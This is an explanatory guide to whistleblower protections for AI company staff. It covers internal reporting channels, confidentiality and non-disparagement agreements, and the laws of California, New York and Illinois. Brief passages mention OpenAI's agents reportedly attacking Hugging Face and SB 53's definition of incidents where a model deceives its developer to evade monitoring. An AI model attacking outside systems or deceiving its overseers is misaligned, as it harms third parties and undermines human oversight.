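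The engineer's model helps people carry out cyberattacks, so it may not fit the second category even if the damage would exceed $1 billion. Her company could still accept the report, but SB 53 might not require it to.

Once someone reports, the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs something like a private inbox that she can check without giving her name. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but the law does not expressly forbid doing so. A reporter who fears a particular executive may therefore want to ask who will see her report.

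An employee can use this channel correctly and still lack protection from retaliation. The channel must accept reports made in good faith, but SB 53's separate ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The law also does not specify who must run the channel or require it to be independent of management.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI's policy does not mention several of the duties in SB 53. The policy does not commit to monthly updates for the person who raised a concern, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or yearly notices of staff rights. It also has no separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law applies regardless, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know what to expect. Anthropic's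 RSP provides for quarterly updates to the board but does not mention monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

### Why companies want to hear concerns first

OpenAI tells staff that safety questions are often best discussed with colleagues because evaluating them takes a lot of context. A result that alarms one engineer may worry a colleague less if they know about a safeguard added later. Internal reports also let the company fix problems early.

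Companies also want to protect confidential information. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids unless the law protects the disclosure, and cited the importance of its technology to US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53, according to Transformer.

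Some evidence suggests that internal reporting benefits companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 public companies in the US. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems, but well-run companies may also encourage more people to speak up. It is uncertain how far the result applies to AI safety, where unsafe conduct may not break any rule and so may not lead to a fine.

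An internal channel works best when senior managers are unaware of the problem. AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely managers are to be unaware, and whether acting on the report would suit the company's commercial interests. In the engineer's case, management already knew about the failed test and profited from releasing the model.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, makes a similar objection to voluntary oversight in general. It responds to a September 2026 White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. They argue that a company under no legal obligation will share what it wants and hide the rest. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The example concerns public disclosure, so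 it does not show that OpenAI's internal channel failed.

### Who should control the channel?

In 2025, Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team. OpenAI has since revised its policy and put Compliance in charge of the hotline and of reviewing safety concerns, though legal staff can still receive misconduct reports. AIWI considers the change a partial improvement because the policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives, HR and the legal team.

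The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that a company's lawyers act for the company and are not obliged to pass a complaint to the government. Their involvement can also make a later lawsuit harder. If the engineer sued for retaliation, she would want to show that the people who fired her knew about her report. The company might claim that its lawyers' discussions of the report were privileged, and OpenAI's policy does not rule out such a claim.

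A promise in a company policy may also be unenforceable. Most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that this right can override a policy's promise not to retaliate. Some laws do not protect people who report only internally. The US Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC.

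AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, but this figure doesn't measure how risky internal reporting is. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had tried internal channels first, so internal reporters would probably make up most of the retaliation cases even if every route were equally risky. Employers are also less likely to punish someone for an SEC report they don't know about.

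Ganz and Koch recommend that companies make the channel independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. Ideally, they say, staff could also report directly to the board. Anthropic has adopted part of this by sending reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. At OpenAI, Compliance can refer a safety concern to a board committee, but under the policy staff have no direct route to that committee and no way to appeal if Compliance decides against a referral.

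A board can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a dangerous model, which a compliance officer generally cannot do. But directors also have a duty to the company, and they would probably need company staff to investigate a technical complaint. Board control would therefore help protect the person reporting from a particular executive more than it would help settle a conflict between the company's interests and the public's.

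### The campaign to publish policies

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called "Publish Your Policies". More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). OpenAI was then the only leading AI developer with a public whistleblowing policy, which it had first published after a scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, and AIWI praised the company because no scandal or regulator had forced it to publish.

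The campaign's page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, rates how much a company discloses about its whistleblowing system:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy and gives contact details or a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** the full policy is public.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

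AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. All six met Level 0, and none met Level 2. Only OpenAI met Level 1, but the ratings table predates Anthropic's publication. The ratings measure openness, so a company could score well even if the policy it published was bad.

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies because the policies contain no trade secrets. It points to companies in other industries that already do so, including Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

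With help from whistleblowing scholars, lawyers and advocates, AIWI also compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with Transparency International's principles and the EU directive, and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the assessment, so the changes may not be a response to AIWI. The assessment is preliminary and covers only the policy's text, not how OpenAI treats people who use it.

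The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on the kinds of report their policies protect. Three companies scored 10 and five scored zero on reports that a company had breached its own safety commitments. Only two scored above zero on reports that a company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or had suppressed safety results. The institute did this work in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. Some of the zeros may be for protections that a company has but has not disclosed.

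## Can a confidentiality agreement stop someone from reporting?

A company's staff have usually signed contracts that limit what they can tell outsiders, even if the company has a whistleblowing policy. American law prevents these contracts from blocking many reports to regulators. It protects people much less if they speak to a journalist or an outside safety group. The threat of a lawsuit can also deter people from making reports that the law protects.

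### What the contracts forbid

The engineer whose model failed its safety test probably signed an NDA when she joined. It would deter her from sharing the test result with anyone outside the company, whether as a document or in her own words. She could still criticise the release using published facts, unless she had also signed a non-disparagement agreement. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay, and even a true statement that reveals no secret can breach it.

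Many technology companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests, or becomes earned, in stages as the employee stays at the company. People who leave normally lose only their unvested equity. An equity condition can make vested equity depend on signing or obeying another agreement. The company can then cancel a critic's equity instead of suing her, and she would have to sue to get it back. This can deter any report that the company might call a breach.

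An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decisions courts rarely overturn. It doesn't forbid reporting, and a regulator can still investigate the company. But it can make the agreement's other clauses faster to enforce and harder to challenge, which matters most to someone thinking of speaking publicly.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause, and expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he still wasn't completely free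 to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining remained in force.

Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within a week, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

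The reversal spared Kokotajlo the loss he had expected, but it left ordinary NDAs in place. As Bullock and Arnold note, it also did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms, so another AI company could still do the same.

In July 2024, whistleblowers sent the SEC a complaint about a wider set of OpenAI contracts. They alleged in the complaint, which The Washington Post made public, that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any SEC whistleblower award. They also said the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer.

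In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the complaint, wrote to OpenAI about its agreements. In May 2025, he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would stop contracts from waiving the rights it creates. The SEC usually keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, so people who complain to the agency can wait years to learn what it did.

### What a carve-out permits

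Most modern NDAs contain a carve-out. Suppose the engineer's version, written in the usual style, reads as follows:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents you from reporting possible violations of law to any government agency, or from making other disclosures that whistleblower law protects. You do not need the company's permission to do so.

This wording permits the engineer to report to a government agency, such as the SEC or the state Attorney General. Some companies also name Congress, but this wording does not, so the engineer could not be sure that talking to a senator's aide would qualify. Talking to a newspaper clearly would not, and neither would talking to a non-profit such as METR, even though its staff might understand the test result better than the Attorney General's would.

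The engineer may report a possible violation of law, whether or not she can prove it. The phrase about other protected disclosures covers only those that a statute already protects. The last sentence is valuable because asking for permission would warn the company that she was about to report it.

The carve-out covers the engineer's letter to the Attorney General, because it reports suspected false advertising.

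Suppose instead that the company has said nothing about the test and no rule forbids the release. She sends the same official the same result and warns that criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals. The danger is just as great, but she has not reported a possible violation of law. Unless another law protects the letter, the company can treat it as a breach of the NDA.

A lawyer might find a violation that the engineer had missed. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists failure to tell potential investors about major risks as a possible securities violation at AI companies. If the company had raised money while hiding the failed test from investors, the engineer might have something to report to the SEC, but she may not know what investors were told.

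### Laws that override the contract

Even without a carve-out, several laws limit what a company can enforce against the engineer in California:

| Law | Permitted recipients | Subject of the report | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Possible violations of securities law | Other recipients; dangers with no link to securities law |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Suspected violations of any law | The press; safety groups; lawful dangers |
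| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Government agencies and certain people inside the company | Suspected violations of any law | The press; safety groups; lawful dangers |
| California's Silenced No More Act | No fixed list | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Confidential information that doesn't involve such acts |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Certain catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | The press; safety groups; staff who don't work on safety incidents |

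Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract alone. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting.

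The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. An award can be worth 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, so waiving it removes a strong reason to report. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI made a similar allegation.

The trade-secret immunity, which Congress passed in 2016, covers reports to many more agencies and about any kind of suspected lawbreaking. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public.

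The engineer could therefore describe confidential details of the test to Psst's lawyers if she suspected false advertising. She could not rely on the immunity if she thought the release was reckless but lawful, although attorney-client privilege might still keep the conversation private. The experts who answer questions through AIWI's Third Opinion are not acting as her lawyers, so the immunity would not cover sending them trade secrets.

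Employers have to mention the immunity in contracts that deal with trade secrets, including those with contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret case, which is one reason carve-outs are so common. The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, but the statute does not expressly bar a claim for breach of the NDA. To defeat that claim, the engineer may need to rely on another law or persuade a court that enforcing the NDA would be against public policy.

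California's Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers from adopting or enforcing policies that stop staff from reporting suspected violations to the government. SB 53 applies a similar ban to contracts, and the staff it covers can report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law.

The Silenced No More Act is unusual because it doesn't limit who may hear the report. Since 2022, it has made separation agreements unenforceable to the extent that they stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and other conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. A former employee could rely on it when speaking to a reporter about harassment. The engineer would have a harder argument, because the company could say that misleading customers was not an act "in the workplace". Employers may still protect trade secrets and other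 confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

### Taking documents

A right to report does not automatically include a right to copy files. Courts tend to ask what the employee took, why she needed it and whom she gave it to.

Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data from her employer, a General Dynamics subsidiary, to support a claim that it had defrauded the government. In 2011, a federal appeals court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The judges suggested that even if public policy can excuse a whistleblower for taking documents, she must show why she reasonably needed them. Cafasso could not show this because she had copied far too much, with too little selection.

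Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, took bank documents and reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017, a federal judge refused to throw out his defence that public policy protected him. A jury later awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

The trade-secret immunity may not get a lawsuit dismissed early. The insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. In 2016 a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the claim because it was still unclear what the documents contained and whether Loftus would use them only to investigate lawbreaking. The immunity also does not excuse unauthorised access. The engineer would be safer taking only the page that records the failed test than the whole evaluation folder, and safer still letting a lawyer decide whether she needs a copy.

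### How Meta enforced its agreement

Facebook, now called Meta, fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause. The agreement also barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products, according to *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), her lawsuit against Meta. She says she had no reasonable alternative, because Meta made her family's health coverage and her claim for more than $300,000 in work expenses depend on signing. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026).

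In 2024 Sarah Wynn-Williams sent the SEC a 78-page report alleging sexual assault, unlawful dealings with the Chinese government and false testimony to Congress. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in the United States in March 2025, four days after Meta began arbitration against her. Meta called the book's allegations false and defamatory, but it did not have to prove this to the arbitrator because her agreement with Meta covered true criticism as well.

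The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without Wynn-Williams, who says Meta sent the notice to a defunct email address. He found that Meta would probably win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without urgent relief, as KQED reported. Five days after Meta applied, he ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta, even if she believed her statements were true. He could not block the book because the publishers had never signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

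The order kept the exceptions in Wynn-Williams's severance agreement, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. But when Gowen refused to lift the order, he suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they might repeat the book's claims in public. An insider whose contract allows formal testimony therefore cannot assume that it also allows briefing a legislator's staff before a hearing.

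Meta has asked for $50,000 in damages for each breach of the agreement. In March 2026, it also asked a second arbitrator to make Wynn-Williams pay $1,500 for each breach of the order, citing talks she had given. Wynn-Williams says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book at those talks. One of Meta's lawyers had attended a talk and taken photographs. The arbitrator put off a decision, but warned that Wynn-Williams would probably violate the order if she appeared at an event where she knew, or should have known, that her book was on sale.

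At the Hay Festival in Wales that May, she sat through her own panel without speaking. Meta responded, "This is an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone", according to Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’*. An arbitrator did issue the order, but Meta had requested it and was seeking penalties under it.

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026. She argued that she had signed under duress and that Meta had publicly abandoned such restrictions. In 2018 it promised to stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration, and in 2022 it told shareholders that it did not use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff discussing workplace conduct. She also relied on the Silenced No More Act, although she had signed more than four years before its rules on separation agreements took effect.

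On 4 September, the judge ruled that Wynn-Williams had waited too long to challenge the order in court, because she had taken part in the arbitration for over a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. The order still prevented her from discussing her experiences at Facebook when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, according to *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026). Someone in her position who thinks a clause is invalid should get advice on going to court before taking part in arbitration.

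### The case for secrecy, and its cost

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival with stolen model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could run the model without paying to develop it. Criminals could also learn how to use the model for an attack from a detailed account of the engineer's failed test.

These reasons support NDAs better than non-disparagement agreements. A company can already use an NDA to protect its secrets and defamation law to answer damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement agreement also lets it suppress criticism that is true and reveals nothing confidential. Companies can reply, as Meta does, that the former employee accepted money for her silence, and that the promise may bind both sides. Meta had also agreed not to disparage Wynn-Williams, and she says it broke that promise when its spokesman posted that the company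 had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

Even a confidentiality clause that a court would refuse to enforce can help a company deter reporting. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower who might eventually win. She would have to pay for lawyers and live with the uncertainty for years, while the company could treat the case as a routine expense. Wynn-Williams called such a dispute "one person against a building full of lawyers" in a lecture described in Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

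Nobody can count the reports such clauses have prevented, since people who stay silent rarely leave a record. Kokotajlo and Wynn-Williams both spoke despite the risk, so they are probably harder to deter than most employees. Yet even Wynn-Williams has become cautious about subjects the order leaves open. In March 2026, the arbitrator confirmed that she could speak about matters such as AI, as long as she avoided Meta and her book. By June, she still had not decided whether to accept an invitation to speak about AI at the University of Michigan.

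## Does US law protect a report of a danger that breaks no law?

Most of the laws that override a confidentiality agreement apply only to reports of suspected lawbreaking. An employee who thinks her company is doing something dangerous but lawful has much less protection. Congress has protected such reports in a few industries. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from LawAI, a group that researches AI law. No equivalent federal law covers AI developers, so an employee's protection depends mainly on the state she works in and her job.

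### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but only if they reasonably believe that their information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Believing that the company is being reckless is not enough.

The section also protects some people who have not reported anything. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not punish an employee because it thinks she might report, because she refused to take part in unlawful activity, or because a relative made a protected report. The protection for relatives matters around San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. A new employer also may not punish an employee for a report she made at an earlier job.

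All of this still depends on a breach of law. If the engineer refuses to help release a model she expects to kill people, section 1102.5 protects her refusal only if the release would be illegal.

If no statute covers an employee, she may still be able to sue under the common law, the rules judges have developed through their decisions. Courts in many states forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and public safety can count as such a policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed, so the engineer would have to risk her job before she found out.

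### Why securities law rarely helps

Two federal laws protect whistleblowers at many American companies, but Congress wrote both to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report certain kinds of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of those companies' private contractors. An employer can't use an earlier agreement to force a claim into arbitration, and an employee who wins can get back her job and her lost pay.

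The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies and offers double back pay. But it protects employees only if they reported a possible violation of securities law to the SEC before the company retaliated.

An engineer at a private AI company gets little protection from Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley usually doesn't apply to her employer, and Dodd-Frank doesn't protect a warning she gives only to her manager. If she goes to the SEC, she has to describe a wrong done to investors, even though her concern is the danger to the public. A company that has told its investors everything about a dangerous model could release it without breaking securities law.

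If the company listed its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley would begin to protect internal reports, but still only those about fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The same limit already applies to staff at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### What SB 53 adds

California filled part of the gap in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee can report a lawful danger and keep her protection from retaliation if she meets five conditions:

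1. She works for a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. She is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
3. She has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
4. The danger results from a catastrophic risk.
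5. She tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The second condition excludes much of a company's staff, though exactly how much is unclear. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

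Read broadly, the law covers anyone who works on information security, because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, they help to address the risk of stolen weights. A narrow reading would limit coverage to the safety team, or to the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. The California Legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally, which favours the broad reading. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, so receiving a notice is some evidence that the company considers an employee covered.

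The fourth condition is the most demanding. It uses the same definition that limits SB 53's internal channel, which requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through one of four routes, such as an autonomous cyberattack or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

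A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as lost property. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

LawAI argues that these numbers will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk that precisely. A model that threatened hundreds of lives might not qualify if the deaths would occur in separate incidents. The engineer's original test result may not qualify either, because her model helps people carry out cyberattacks rather than acting on its own.

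A reporter can also lose her protection by choosing the wrong recipient. SB 53 told California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system through which companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. But that office is not one of the recipients to whom a covered employee can safely report a danger that breaks no law. She can instead write to the Attorney General or use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

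If an employee meets all the conditions and shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so must consider whether the firing would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

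SB 53 lacks the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5, so a covered employee may be able to describe a danger in more technical detail. But SB 53 doesn't expressly block a trade-secret lawsuit, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking, so she would be wise to leave out any detail that the Attorney General doesn't need.

Her report may also result in no action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General can pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. From 2027, the office must also publish anonymised figures each year on the employee reports it has reviewed.

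### Three people with the same test result

Suppose the test had shown that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company installs the safeguards its published safety framework requires, describes them accurately and releases the model. Three people in California have seen the result and think the safeguards are too weak to prevent an attack that could kill thousands. One is the engineer, whose job is to evaluate risk. Another is a sales engineer who helps customers install the model. The third works for a firm the company hired to repeat the test. Each writes to the Attorney General.

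In a second version of the story, the company skips a safeguard that its framework requires. The company is large enough for SB 53 to make its framework binding. Their protection would then be as follows:

| Who reports | The release is dangerous but lawful | The release breaches the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 and section 1102.5 both protect her |
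| Sales engineer | Probably no protection | Section 1102.5 protects him |
| Employee of the testing firm | Probably no protection | Section 1102.5 protects her against her own firm, but perhaps not against the AI company |

When the release is lawful, only the risk evaluator can rely on SB 53. The sales engineer might argue that he manages risk because he helps customers set up safeguards, but a court might not agree. He could tell the evaluator what he knows and let her make the report. But if the company found out, the law might not protect him for telling her, since she may have no authority to investigate.

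The outside tester may understand the danger as well as the evaluator does, but she isn't employed by a frontier developer. Lawyers could argue that a contractor who works full-time for one AI company is really its employee, but that argument would be harder to make for someone employed by an independent testing firm.

A breach of the framework gives all three people something unlawful to report. The tester can rely on section 1102.5 even though her client, not her own firm, broke the law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, cites a 2013 appeals court ruling that the section covers reports of unlawful activity by third parties.

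Her firm therefore cannot legally fire her for the report, but the AI company could stop hiring the firm. Section 1102.5 treats some client businesses as employers when they take workers from a labour contractor. This could help a tester whom an agency had placed inside the AI company, but probably not one whose firm carries out its own tests and delivers a report.

### When a broken safety promise becomes a violation

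Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy might have broken no law. Now a large frontier developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover subjects such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities, when it applies safeguards and how it protects its model weights. These commitments are legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), and a breach can cost the company up to $1 million.

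Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty. But a breach of the framework also violates a state statute, so any employee in California can report it under section 1102.5. This may help more people than SB 53's own protection for reports of danger, because employees don't need to work in safety or predict 50 casualties.

Companies still control what they promise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must stop. An employee can check a promise like "We will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons", while "We will consider the results of biological testing before release" is much harder to break. A company that fears reports from its staff has a reason to choose the vaguer wording, although this would make it harder to persuade the public that its framework means anything.

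A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. An employee who reports a breach during that period could later learn that the company had already removed the commitment. Her report should still be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the old version applied, so it would help her to keep a note of the published version she relied on.

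SB 53 also covers statements outside the framework. It forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a chief executive announces that every model passes a biological weapons test when the latest one has failed, an employee can report the statement. But if he honestly promises to run such a test next year and the company later cancels it, the promise may not have been false when he made it.

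Consumer-protection law covers more subjects. A company can break it by misleading customers about something that matters to them, even if the danger is not catastrophic. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook of deceiving users by promising to keep their information private and then letting others see it. A safety promise could be deceptive in the same way, particularly if the company used it to sell a product. The case would be weaker if the promise appeared only in a technical document that few customers had read, or if it was as general as "we take safety seriously".

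Securities law applies when the broken promise misleads investors about something important to their decision. A company may be committing fraud if it raises money by describing a strict release policy that its executives plan to ignore. If it follows the policy for a year and then abandons it, it probably hasn't committed fraud unless it keeps telling investors that the policy is in force. An employee in California who suspects fraud can qualify for protection under both Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 by reporting it to the SEC.

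### New York and Illinois

New York protects reports of lawful dangers much more broadly. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers an employee who reasonably believes her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to any job in any industry and sets no minimum number of victims. Since 2022, it has also covered former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers.

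The sales engineer would therefore be much safer in New York than in California. The outside tester might not be, because section 740 refers to the practices of the reporter's own employer, and the danger comes from the AI company, which is her firm's client. A tester whom the AI company hired directly as an individual contractor would have a stronger claim.

New York protects an employee who reports to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature, but not one who goes to the press. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer. She can skip this step in some circumstances, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem. The engineer's managers knew about the failed test and released the model anyway, so she could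 probably go straight to a public body.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and requires more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen. It appears to add no protection against retaliation, but workers in New York need that less because section 740 already covers reports of both lawbreaking and danger. Once RAISE is in force, someone who learns that her company missed the 72-hour deadline will be able to report that as a violation.

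Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but employees there can instead rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which, as LawAI notes, protects people in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger. That standard is easier to meet than the reasonable belief that California and New York require, because an honest but badly mistaken employee may still qualify.

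Because of these differences, an employee who moves from a company's New York office to its San Francisco headquarters may lose protection for a report that would have been covered before the move. Remote staff may want to ask a lawyer which state's law governs their employment before they report.

### How broad should the test be?

The main argument for a broad test is that lawmakers can't list every way a new technology might hurt people. LawAI gives the example of a model that is extremely effective at helping people build conventional explosives and use them in terrorist attacks. SB 53's list of weapons doesn't include conventional explosives, so a risk evaluator who warned the Attorney General about this model might have no protection unless the company had also broken a law. In New York or Illinois, she could argue that the danger was substantial and specific without matching it to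 a list.

A broad test also lets people report earlier. An engineer may know that a safeguard fails without knowing how many people the failure would hurt. Under SB 53, she has to form a reasonable belief about the scale before she speaks, and her employer's lawyers can later dispute her estimate. The company can make that estimate better than she can because it has more data and more experts.

Employers reply that vague words such as "substantial" make it hard to know which complaints the law protects. Engineers at an AI company disagree about risk every day, and if any disagreement might be a protected disclosure, managers could hesitate to discipline someone who had recently lost an argument about a release. SB 53's thresholds and list of dangers give companies a clearer rule. Limiting protection to people who work on risk should also produce better-informed reports.

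LawAI warns that a broad law could also let staff pass secrets to competitors or reveal dangerous abilities to criminals. That risk is a better reason to restrict who can receive a report than to restrict which dangers count. A competitor learns nothing when an engineer describes the explosives risk confidentially to the Attorney General. New York combines a broad definition of danger with a short list of recipients, and usually gives the employer the first chance to respond. Employers still face some uncertainty, but employers in every other industry in the state already face the same uncertainty.

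SB 53's restriction to safety staff is harder to justify, because a sales engineer may be the first to see customers misuse a model. The requirement of reasonable cause would already exclude a report based on rumor.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but it has not done so for state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal rules already override some of them.

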